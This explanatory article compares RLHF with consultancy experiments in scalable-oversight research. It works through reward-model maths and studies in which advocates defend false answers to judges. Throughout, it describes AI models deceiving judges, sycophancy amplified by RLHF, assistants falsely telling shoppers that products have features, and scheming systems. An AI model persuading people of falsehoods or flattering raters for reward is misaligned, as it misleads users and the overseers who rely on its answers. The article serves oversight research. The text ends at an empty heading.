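# How rating AI answers in preference training differs from judging a consultant

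## How RLHF and consultancy work, and why they were compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers ask people to compare the model's answers, train a second model to predict those comparisons, and then train the language model to score well under the second model. It has been a standard part of building chat assistants since the early 2020s.

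Consultancy is an experiment about supervision in which one expert, a person or an AI model, argues for an answer to a question, and a judge who knows less decides whether to believe it. In the usual version, the experimenters choose the answer, and half of the time they choose a false one.

Researchers have linked RLHF and consultancy since 2023, when the inventors of consultancy described it as a worst-case variant of RLHF. The worry is that if judges believe consultants who argue for falsehoods, raters may reward convincing falsehoods too, and training will produce more of them. Whether this inference holds depends on the details of both procedures.

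### From ratings to a trained model

The reference case for RLHF in language models is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they built it. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of a set of roughly 13,000 prompts, and they trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. This gave them a starting policy. (A policy is the language model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each prompt.)

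Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts in a second set, a contractor acting as a rater ranked between four and nine sampled answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. On average, two raters agreed about 73% of the time.

The comparisons are the raw material for the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To get from "this answer beat that one" to a number, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it in this form, where r is the score and A and B are two answers to the same prompt:

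P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Developers adjust the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the raters' actual choices. In practice, they minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

Liu and colleagues use a real pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was true at its last update and that the user should check a current source. The user preferred the second answer. Suppose, with invented scores, that a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives the user's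 choice a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss on this pair is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the user had preferred the Zuma answer, the loss would have been about 1.70, and the next update would have strongly pushed that answer's score up and the Ramaphosa answer's score down.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. More importantly for the comparison with consultancy, the formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true. The Ramaphosa answer gets its higher score because a person preferred it. If people reliably preferred the wrong name, the same calculation would train the reward model to score the wrong name higher.

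In the last step the developers train the policy to raise its score. The policy receives a prompt, writes one answer, gets a number from the reward model, and the episode ends. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this would drive the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting policy. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity that training pushes up is

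r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the current policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which gives the penalty its name.

If β is 0.1 and training has made the Ramaphosa answer ten times more probable than it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, about 0.23, and the answer nets 1.77. A third answer, an odd string of flattery and disclaimers, might score 2.3 on the reward model, but the policy can give it only by making it 10,000 times more probable than it was at the start. Its penalty is then 0.92 and it nets 1.38, so the policy does better with the ordinary answer. The ranking would flip if β were small enough, or if the reward model overrated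 the odd string by enough.

No rater takes part in this last step, and the roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. Developers can collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers and fit a new reward model. In the InstructGPT project, however, most comparisons came from policies trained only by imitation, so the raters had mostly not seen the kind of answer that the final policy would give.

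### The consultant and the judge

Consultancy comes from research on debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before one judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge could supervise experts who know far more than the judge does. To test whether the opponent helps, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues built consultancy, a version without an opponent, for comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

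The researchers took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The questions were about science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The researchers used only hard questions, which most readers given 45 seconds with the story got wrong and all readers given unlimited time got right. They kept two of each question's four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers had most often marked as the best distractor. Only the consultant could read the story, and because it was fiction, the judge could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge.

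A coin flip decided which of the two options the consultant had to defend. The consultant and the judge then took turns. In each round the consultant could write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 quoted from the story. The interface marked quotations as verbatim, so they were the only part of the exchange the judge could trust. The judge could ask questions, request a longer excerpt, or argue for the other answer to see how the consultant responded. The judge also stated a probability for each option, and decided after every round whether to continue.

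A score gave the judge a reason to be both accurate and quick:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once on even odds scores −1. One who continues three times and ends at 90% on the correct answer scores −0.30, while 90% on the wrong answer after the same three rounds scores −3.47. Confident mistakes are therefore very expensive.

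Michael and colleagues prove that the rule is strictly proper, so judges get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Leaving the turn penalty aside, a judge who is 70% sure has an expected score of −0.88 if they report 70% and −1.10 if they report 90%. Because of the term in t, a judge should continue to another round only if they expect to gain more than 0.05 from it. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores and competed only for a place on a leaderboard.

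The 19 participants all worked for New York University, and 12 were undergraduates on its debate team. In some sessions GPT-4 played the consultant, prompted to make the best case for its side and never concede. Nobody trained a model on the judges' verdicts. The original study is an experiment on judging, with humans or a prompted model as advocates, and its link to RLHF is an argument by analogy.

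### The worst-case claim

Michael and colleagues begin that argument with a weakness of RLHF. They write that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will make models "merely *sound* truthful". Consultancy puts a person in the same position as those raters. In both settings, they argue, one non-expert deals with one unreliable expert, and no rival expert is there to point out errors.

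The researchers themselves named two differences. First, consultancy is openly adversarial when the consultant has the wrong answer, because the consultant knows it is wrong and tries to mislead the judge. In RLHF, dishonest behavior would have to arise implicitly, as a by-product of what raters reward. Their example is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user. They used "worst case" to mean that the experiment deliberately produces dishonesty that training might produce by accident. Second, the error rates may differ, since a consultant argues for the wrong answer exactly half of the time, "whereas an RLHF model may be more than 50% accurate".

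The coin flip was meant to make the comparison with debate fair. Debate with one true and one false side starts the judge at even odds, so consultancy has to do the same. One of the people behind the experiments explained this in a reply to Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), a post that argued for letting the consultant choose its own answer. In the reply's example, a model trained with RLHF is right 90% of the time, so a judge could reach 90% accuracy by agreeing with everything, without supervising the model at all. That figure would not measure how much the judge had learned from the exchange. Starting from even odds makes it possible to see how much the protocol contributes. The same person added that nobody meant consultancy with a 50/50 split as a practical way to get questions answered.

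That is a good reason to use the coin flip for measurement, but it weakens the analogy. The design removes the expert's usual accuracy to isolate what the judge adds, so it is a poor guide to how often a rater will approve something false. That rate depends on how many errors reach raters and which errors they are, both of which the experimenters set.

Consultancy is not the worst case in every respect. Its judge can ask questions, can stop when satisfied, and learns the correct answer after each session. A rater in the InstructGPT project had none of these advantages. Michael and colleagues remark that interaction makes consultancy "a stronger and more realistic baseline". Elsewhere in the paper they contrast their interactive judge with the non-interactive reward model of RLHF, though they do not list this among the differences between RLHF and consultancy. The rater does have one advantage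 over the judge. Someone who ranks four to nine answers side by side will often see a wrong answer next to a right one, whereas the judge in consultancy hears the case for only one answer.

### How later studies used the comparison

The baseline spread quickly, and so did the comparison to RLHF. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran every question twice, once with the consultant on each side, instead of choosing the side by coin flip. They also fixed the number of rounds in advance. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did the same with weaker language models as judges, on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images.

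Kenton and colleagues changed the analogy slightly when they restated it. They say consultancy simulates a worst-case variant of RLHF "in which human feedback can't distinguish correct/incorrect answers". For Michael and colleagues, the worst case was an expert who sets out to deceive. Here it is feedback that carries no information about truth. Either assumption can hold without the other. If the judge truly could not distinguish the answers, accuracy would be 50% and there would be nothing to measure, so the experiments are better read as testing how close judges come to that point. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for debate to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and they stress that they only prompted their models and did not train them. They also scored a version called open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer,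 and consider it more representative of real training.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, came closer to RLHF by training the consultant. They describe consultancy both as a worst-case variant of RLHF and, more modestly, as a simplified version of its oversight process. Their consultant was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from the earlier experiments. Without fine-tuning, the judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, and they wanted that rate to match the protocol's even odds that the consultant was arguing for the correct answer. The consultant gave two speeches, and the judge asked no questions.

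Much of the training method is the same as in RLHF. The consultant wrote pairs of alternative speeches, and the judge's confidence in the consultant's answer served as the reward for each. The Bradley–Terry formula turned the difference between the two rewards into a target probability that one speech would be preferred to the other. With the scaling factor of 10 used for consultancy, a speech that left the judge 60% confident should be preferred to one that left the judge 40% confident with probability σ(2), about 0.88. The researchers then trained the consultant with a variant of direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to such preferences without a separate round of reinforcement learning. A coefficient β again held the policy near its starting point.

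But the two speeches in a pair always defended the same answer, so training could only teach the consultant to argue better for its assigned answer, not to give a different one. In the PRISM example, the two candidate responses named different presidents, and a policy trained on that comparison learns to say Ramaphosa. Even the consultancy study that most resembles RLHF therefore leaves out one of the main things RLHF does, which is to change the answers a model gives.

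The analogy is still in use. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assigned the consultant each of the two answers in separate runs and described this as simulating the RLHF training signal. Others have moved away from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the advocate defend its own solution, arguing that making it defend an answer it would not endorse can leave consultancy "artificially weak". Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, replaced consultancy with an actual training run as the comparison for debate, using an AI judge instead of human raters to supply the reward.

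| | Assigned consultancy (2023 protocol) | RLHF (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the answer | The experimenters, by coin flip | The policy |
| What the judge or rater must decide | Which of two given answers about a hidden story is correct | Which of several outputs responds best to a prompt |
| Who judges | A person who has not read the story | Raters while the data are collected, then a reward model during training |
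| Can the judge ask questions? | Yes, for as many rounds as the judge likes | No |
| What is optimized | The judge's belief in the assigned answer, through the advocate's own effort or a prompt | The reward model's score, minus the KL penalty |

RLHF differs from consultancy in three ways that affect whether findings about consultants are warnings about RLHF. First, an RLHF policy chooses its own answer, so it will argue for a falsehood only where the falsehood scores better than the truth. Second, most of the prompts that raters see are ordinary requests, many of them for a piece of writing, rather than hard questions with a decoy answer and an advocate assigned to defend it. Third, training optimizes against a learned reward model rather than a person who can grow suspicious and ask for another quotation. The first two differences suggest that consultancy overstates the danger. The third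 could mean that consultancy understates it, because a policy can keep searching a fixed reward model for mistakes long after a human judge would have become suspicious.

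## Theory: what changes when the advocate chooses its answer

The effect of letting an RLHF policy pick its own answer depends on which answers are easy to defend, and we can calculate it from two numbers per question. The convincingness of the correct answer, c, is the probability the judge gives to that answer after hearing the advocate's best case for it. The convincingness of the incorrect answer, i, is defined the same way. Roger used these two quantities to argue for letting the consultant choose its answer (open consultancy).

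The two numbers don't have to add up to 1, because one is the probability that the judge believes the advocate when it argues for the truth, and the other is the probability that the judge believes it when it argues for the falsehood. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes a truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. For a very trusting judge, both numbers could be close to 1.

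### Assigned answers and chosen answers

Suppose that a coin flip assigns the answer, and that the judge then picks each answer with the probability they give it. When the consultant has the correct answer, the judge is right with probability c. When the consultant has the incorrect answer, the judge is right only if they don't believe it, which happens with probability 1 − i. Each case comes up half of the time, so

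accuracy = ½c + ½(1 − i) = ½ + (c − i)/2

If c and i are equal, accuracy is 50%, however persuasive the consultant is.

This result depends on how the judge turns beliefs into verdicts. If c and i are both above one half, a judge who always picks the likelier answer will always side with the consultant and be right exactly half of the time. A judge who knows how convincing true and false answers usually are can do much better. If true answers reach 0.9 and false ones only 0.6, such a judge can reject anything below 0.75 and never make a mistake. The judge in the formula falls between these two.

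When the advocate chooses which answer to argue for, developers train it to be as convincing as possible, then take its choice as the final answer without consulting a judge. A deployed chat assistant works in much the same way, since the user receives the answer the policy picked. The advocate earns c by arguing for the truth and i by arguing for the falsehood, so it is right exactly when c is greater than i. The size of the gap no longer matters. If c is 0.01 higher than i, assignment gives 50.5% accuracy and free choice gives 100%. If c is 0.01 lower, the figures are 49.5% and 0%.

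Consider two types of question, one where the truth is easier to sell and one where the falsehood is.

| Question type | c | i | Accuracy with assigned answers | Accuracy with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth sells better | 0.9 | 0.6 | 65% | 100% |
| Falsehood sells better | 0.6 | 0.8 | 40% | 0% |

Let q be the share of questions on which the false answer is more persuasive than the true one. Accuracy is 0.65 − 0.25q when the advocate is assigned an answer and 1 − q when it chooses freely. These are equal at q = 0.35/0.75, so free choice gives higher accuracy when q is below about 47%.

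Letting the advocate choose its answer also changes which questions the judge gets wrong. If the falsehood is more convincing on 100 of 1,000 questions, a judge who hears assigned answers gets about 375 wrong, including 315 where the truth is more convincing. With free choice, the judge gets only 100 wrong, all of them questions where the falsehood is more convincing. Free choice can therefore raise accuracy while also raising the false approval rate (the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts). A judge accepts 62% of the wrong answers that a coin flip assigns, but would accept 80% of those the advocate chooses, because the advocate gives a wrong answer only where wrong answers are convincing.

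The average accuracy in an assigned experiment therefore doesn't show how an advocate would behave if it could choose its answer. Suppose c is 0.08 higher than i on every question. Assignment gives 54% and free choice gives 100%. Now suppose c is 0.5 higher than i on 30% of questions and 0.1 lower on the other 70%. The average gap is still 0.08 and assignment still gives 54%, but free choice gives 30%. To predict the result of free choice, researchers need c and i for each question.

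### How the starting policy changes the result

So far the advocate has had no initial preference for any answer, so it switches to the falsehood as soon as the falsehood is slightly more convincing. An RLHF policy starts out more likely to give some answers than others, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving away from those initial probabilities.

With the penalty, training pushes up r − β · log(π/π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy. At the best possible policy, every answer must net the same amount, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from an answer that nets less to one that nets more. Setting the net amount equal to a constant and rearranging gives

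π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this result for any reward function, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a shorter proof with a Lagrange multiplier. With one correct and one incorrect answer, the constant cancels and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

odds of the correct answer after training = odds before training × exp((r_correct − r_incorrect)/β)

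Suppose the starting policy is right 90% of the time, so the odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1. If the wrong answer's reward is 0.2 higher and β is 0.05, the odds are multiplied by exp(−0.2/0.05) = exp(−4), or about 0.018. They fall from 9 to about 0.16, which lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to about 14%.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer the wrong answer only 55% of the time. If the reward model copies this slight preference exactly, training on it can still turn a policy that is usually right into one that is usually wrong. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting policy as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence that updates it. With β at 0.05, the update is as large as if 20 independent raters had each provided evidence of 55 to 45 for the wrong answer. This evidence is about what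 raters like, so it bears on the truth only if raters tend to prefer true answers.

How far the policy moves depends on how confident it was to begin with. In all of these cases, the wrong answer's reward is 0.2 higher:

| Correct before training | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 55% | 14% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 95% |

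Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They divide the possible answers into those that show some bad behavior, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and those that don't. The change in how often the bad behavior occurs is proportional to the product of the two groups' starting probabilities. They conclude that when the starting policy is confident in its own knowledge, this product is close to zero and the amplification almost disappears. The table suggests that how confident the policy must be depends on the reward gap and β. At β = 0.05, even a policy that starts out 99% correct loses about a third of its accuracy.

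Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction of the change can depend on how strong the training is. Each answer can be worded in many ways that get different rewards. Suppose every wording of the correct answer scores 0.6, while 99% of the wordings of the wrong answer score 0.3 and the remaining 1% score 0.8. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 8. At β = 0.04, which is stronger training, it cuts them by about a third, because the policy moves far enough towards the rare, high-scoring wordings. As training gets stronger, the best case for each answer matters more than the average case. Since c and i describe the best case for each answer, they fit strong training better.

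In the odds formula, raising the wrong answer's reward by 0.1 has the same effect on the odds as lowering the right answer's reward by 0.1, because the odds depend only on the difference between the two rewards. The formula therefore doesn't support Elasky and colleagues' claim that approving wrong answers is worse for training than rejecting right ones. They argue that a wrong approval teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

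Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a rule of this kind to model which side an advocate takes, with even starting odds and a reward of log c or log i. When β is very large, the advocate chooses at random, as in assigned consultancy. When β is close to zero, it has free choice and almost always takes the more convincing side. On the question where c is 0.9 and i is 0.6, it argues for the truth 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. On the question where c is 0.6 and i is 0.8, it argues for the truth 43% of the time at β = 1 and 5% of the time at β = 0.1.

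If the two rewards are equal, the odds don't change, and the feedback contributes nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the advocate picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score well there without any supervision.

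### What the advocate knows

There are several reasons why an advocate might defend a false answer, and they have different implications for RLHF.

One reason an advocate might argue for a false answer is that someone told it to, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. This is assigned falsehood, and the advocate knows its answer is false. Ordinary RLHF doesn't produce it, because no step in training assigns the policy a position and rewards it for defending that position whether or not it is true. The closest case is when a user asks for a one-sided essay, and that user knows what they asked for.

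An advocate may also believe its false answer, which is sincere error. In the odds formula, this is a policy whose starting odds of being right are below even. RLHF can produce such a policy, mostly by failing to correct it. If the policy starts out right 20% of the time and raters can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, it stays at 20%. If instead the correct answer's reward is 0.2 higher and β is 0.05, it rises to 93%.

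When a model chooses its own answer and hasn't been trained to persuade, its false claims are probably mostly sincere errors. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer, and warned that training on such judgments could amplify the consultant's mistakes. Their finding doesn't mean that c equals i, because the right and wrong choices were on different questions. The comparison doesn't show whether the correct answer would have been more convincing on the questions the consultant got wrong.

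The remaining possibility is reward-driven falsehood, in which the advocate gives a false answer because that kind of answer has earned high rewards. The reward determines what the policy says, whether or not it has the correct answer available, and the policy doesn't need a plan to deceive. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models this case with two responses, one truthful and one false but fluent, each with its own probability of scoring well with the reward model. These probabilities play the same role as c and i. RLHF can produce reward-driven falsehood wherever the false answer gets the higher reward.

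In an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant helped shoppers who could see only the products' prices. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about a feature the shopper wanted, such as whether the cheapest item had it. When the assistant's information showed that the item lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the item had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% of the time after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the figures were 20.9% and 84.5%. The researchers also measured the model's beliefs, using the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

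This is strong evidence that RLHF can produce reward-driven falsehood, but not evidence of how often it does. The shoppers couldn't check the feature, and good news about the cheapest item was likely to please them, so the experiment consisted largely of questions where a false answer would be rated higher than a true one.

The effect is weaker where a model has other ways to win approval, because training then encourages falsehood only to the extent that it helps. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, told two models to stay truthful and trained them on the messages that simulated audiences preferred. This method is a simpler relative of RLHF with no reward model. With one training method, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen3-8B, and from 2.28% to 2.41% for Llama-3.1-8B. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.66% to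 3.97% for the Qwen model but fell from 7.78% to 6.64% for the Llama model.

Liang and colleagues measure a model's indifference to the truth by calculating the correlation between what it claims and what it believes. A strong positive correlation indicates sincerity, even if the beliefs are wrong. A strong negative one indicates systematic lying, and one near zero indicates indifference. Over many questions, an assigned consultant's correlation would be near zero, because a coin flip picks its side regardless of its beliefs. The consultant's side therefore carries no information about the truth, whereas the side an RLHF policy takes usually carries some, since the policy starts out with some knowledge and the truth is often easier to defend.

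### Roger's argument that RLHF is close to open consultancy

Roger was concerned with AI systems that might be scheming, meaning that they work against the people training them while appearing to cooperate. He argued that even such a system can safely choose its own answer, as long as training rewards it for being convincing. The system acts as an expert that picks a side and justifies it. A judge who knows less estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and this estimate is the expert's reward. If the truth is easier to argue for, even a scheming expert has to argue for it to get the highest reward. People then use the side that the trained expert picks on new questions.

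In an appendix to the post, Roger described this as almost the same as ordinary RLHF for following instructions. When a question calls for a justification, a reward model that gives an output a high score is doing nearly the same thing as a judge who finds it convincing. Roger named two exceptions. The reward model may already have the correct answer, and it usually rewards things besides convincingness.

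The second exception changes the inequality. Suppose the true answer is more convincing, at 0.9 against 0.6, but the false answer is shorter and more flattering, which adds 0.4 to its reward. The false answer then scores 1.0 against 0.9, even though a judge who cared only about correctness would have preferred the true one. So c > i is enough for open consultancy to work, but RLHF works only if the true answer's total reward is higher.

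Roger used three toy models to argue that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate as well. In the first, true answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's verdict on any one argument varies a lot, in ways the expert can't predict. Suppose the true answer's average convincingness is a tenth of a standard deviation above neutral and the false answer's is a tenth below. In a debate where the more convincing of the two arguments wins, the true answer wins about 56% of the time. An expert trained under open consultancy always chooses the true answer, because it has the higher average reward.

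Careless raters aren't much of a worry in RLHF, because random mistakes average out over many comparisons. But if raters have a slight, consistent preference for the false answer, it won't average out, and the expert will choose that answer every time.

The second toy model has a judge who can only read Spanish and an expert who doesn't know this. Suppose 5% of the texts are in Spanish. On those texts, a quotation supporting the correct answer makes the judge certain, and on the rest the judge stays at even odds. Debate therefore gets 52.5% of the questions right. An expert who chooses a side earns an average of 0.525 by defending the correct answer and at most 0.5 by defending the wrong one, so the expert always defends the correct answer.

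This works only because the expert doesn't know which texts the judge can read. If it did, it would have no reason to be truthful about the other 95%. An RLHF policy sees the prompt before it answers, so it can learn which kinds of questions raters can check. The inequality then has to hold for each kind of question the policy can recognize, not just on average.

In the third model, the expert has to do a long calculation to find the answer. An assigned advocate has little reason to start the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result will count against its side. An advocate who can choose will do the calculation first and then defend whatever answer comes out. This is an advantage of free choice, but it also depends on c > i. If judges are just as impressed by a confident answer without a calculation, the advocate gains nothing by doing one.

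Roger accepted that open consultancy would fail if AI systems became so persuasive that they could argue equally well for right and wrong answers. In that case, c equals i, and a scheming expert can give the wrong answer on any question, whereas assigned consultancy still gets 50%. Roger replied that anyone who knew a question was like this should flip a coin instead of consulting an AI.

### The replies from Khan and Michael

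Akbir Khan, who worked on the experiments with persuasive debaters, objected that Roger had no reason to assume that true answers are more convincing when a judge hears only one side. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert judge might accept either one alone, but in a debate the judge would have to choose between them, and comparing them would help a lot. On this view, how convincing an answer is depends on the protocol. The two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 1, whereas c and i can both be high when the judge hears only one side.

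Khan is right that c > i is an assumption, and that the case for open consultancy depends on it. To see what happens when it fails, suppose the judge gives either proof, true or false, a probability of 0.8. Assigned consultancy is then 50% accurate, and RLHF leaves the policy where it started. If the false proof is slightly more polished and scores 0.81, an advocate with no starting preferences always chooses it. But a policy that starts out right 90% of the time falls only to 88% when trained with β at 0.05. The starting policy therefore preserves accuracy when the scores are nearly tied, but not when raters clearly prefer the false answer.

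Khan added that assigned consultancy is certainly better when the false answer is more convincing. In the worked example, it does get 40% while free choice gets 0%, but a coin flip with no consultant gets 50%. The advantage of assigned consultancy in such cases comes from assigning the answer at random, and listening to the consultant makes the judge worse. Roger later conceded that the post may have overstated the advantages of open consultancy, and agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AI systems because it matters how arguments interact. He thought only experiments could show when this starts to matter.

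RLHF only partly fits each side of this disagreement. A rater who compares two proofs sees both, and the probabilities of preferring one or the other must add up to 1, as in a debate. But unlike in a debate, nobody points out the false step. If raters would accept either proof on its own but can spot the better one when they see both, RLHF is safer than Khan's example suggests. If they need someone to show them the mistake, the comparison won't help them, and they may prefer the more polished proof.

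Michael, who explained the experiments' coin flip in the same exchange, made the different objection that free choice isn't special to consultancy. A model trained through debate would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win, and would then defend it against the next most likely answer. Roger agreed. With two possible answers, such a model chooses the truth whenever the truth has a better than even chance of winning a debate. In Roger's noisy example that chance is 56%, so a model trained through debate would also choose the truth every time, and consultancy's advantage over debate disappears. The comparison then depends on which protocol makes the truth more convincing on more questions. Michael's point implies that an RLHF policy is free to choose its answer because it is trained on its own answers, and that it would still be free to choose if developers added an opponent.

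Michael also pointed out that judges may stop paying attention once a model is usually right. Then c and i both rise towards 1, the gap between them closes, and the feedback no longer corrects anything, as in OpenTrust. As a precaution, Roger's post had suggested that judges rate each argument as if the side had been assigned at random, giving the advocate no credit for choosing it. Michael suggested concentrating supervision on the cases where the model makes mistakes. Under free choice, those are mostly the questions where the falsehood is more convincing, so judges will also need more time or better evidence to stop approving the wrong answers.

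## Experiments with prompted advocates: assigned answers, chosen answers and questioning

Whether it helps to let advocates choose their answer depends on how often judges believe advocates who are right and how often they believe advocates who are wrong. Several research groups have measured both rates, using people or prompted language models to defend an assigned side. Because none of these advocates learned from the judges' verdicts, the experiments show how judges respond to a case for an answer, but not which answers training would lead a model to argue for.

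### Judging an assigned answer

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Judges chose the correct answer in 74% of the 96 sessions where a person played the consultant and in 84% of the 154 debates between two people. If the two protocols were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0 for consultant sessions.

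The 74% is an average of two different rates. Human consultants who defended the false answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. If the coin flip split the sessions evenly, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants, since 88 and 60 average to 74. In terms of the theory above, c was about 0.88 and i about 0.40, though these are averages over many questions and consultants, not results for the strongest possible case for each answer.

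The researchers read the roughly 25 consultancies that judges got wrong. In 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and in 24% the consultant had exploited a false intuition of the judge's. Raters are in much the same position as these judges unless they can look things up.

With GPT-4 as the consultant, the pattern reversed. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the false answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the true one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, and that judges who caught it lying could tell which side it was on. When GPT-4 was honest, judges could never be sure that they hadn't missed a lie, so some doubt remained. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human consultants did, so it often gave little support for true answers.

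GPT-4's false approval rate was therefore 13%, compared with 40% for people. GPT-4 was a 2023 model trained to be helpful and honest, and the researchers say they may not have optimized its prompt enough, so the human figure is the better guide to what a capable advocate can do.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill more directly, by making the same kind of consultant more persuasive. They mainly used best-of-N sampling, in which the consultant writes N versions of its argument and another model picks the one most likely to win the judge over. As consultants won more often, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate. The extra persuasiveness helped consultants arguing for false answers more than those arguing for true ones. The researchers attribute this to RLHF-trained models already arguing well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones, which leaves more room for improvement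 when they argue for incorrect answers.

When each GPT-4-Turbo consultant's argument was picked from 16 versions, human judges were right 78% of the time and language-model judges 54%. With debate, the figures were 88% for humans and 76% for models. Among judges who heard no advocate and had not read the story, humans were right 60% of the time and models 48%.

Part of the fall in accuracy follows from arithmetic. The consultant's overall success rate is the average of c and i, while the judge's accuracy depends on the difference between them. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge in 80% of all sessions. Even if it always succeeds with true answers, it must also succeed with 60% of false ones, so the judge can be right at most 70% of the time. If the consultant always succeeds, the judge's accuracy is 50%. Accuracy can therefore fall a long way while true answers remain more convincing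 than false ones, in which case a policy that chooses its own answer would still do best by telling the truth.

The 54% for language-model judges means that true answers succeeded 8 percentage points more often than false ones. In the theory section, the same gap was compatible both with an advocate that chooses its own answers and is always right and with one that is usually wrong. Percentage points may also be a misleading scale. Roger predicted that further optimization would shrink the gap in percentage points but widen it in log odds. If success rates went from 70% and 40% to 98% and 88%, for example, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 10, while the odds ratio would nearly double, from 3.5 to 6.7. A Bradley–Terry reward is on the log-odds scale, so the prediction, if correct, favors RLHF.

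Khan and colleagues also looked at whether judges' errors average out. Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on the same transcript raised accuracy by 4 points in debate but lowered it slightly in consultancy. The judge was evidently making the same mistakes each time. Pooling the verdicts of different people raised accuracy in both debate and consultancy. A reward model also pools ratings, but this removes only the errors on which raters disagree.

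### Why half of the answers were false

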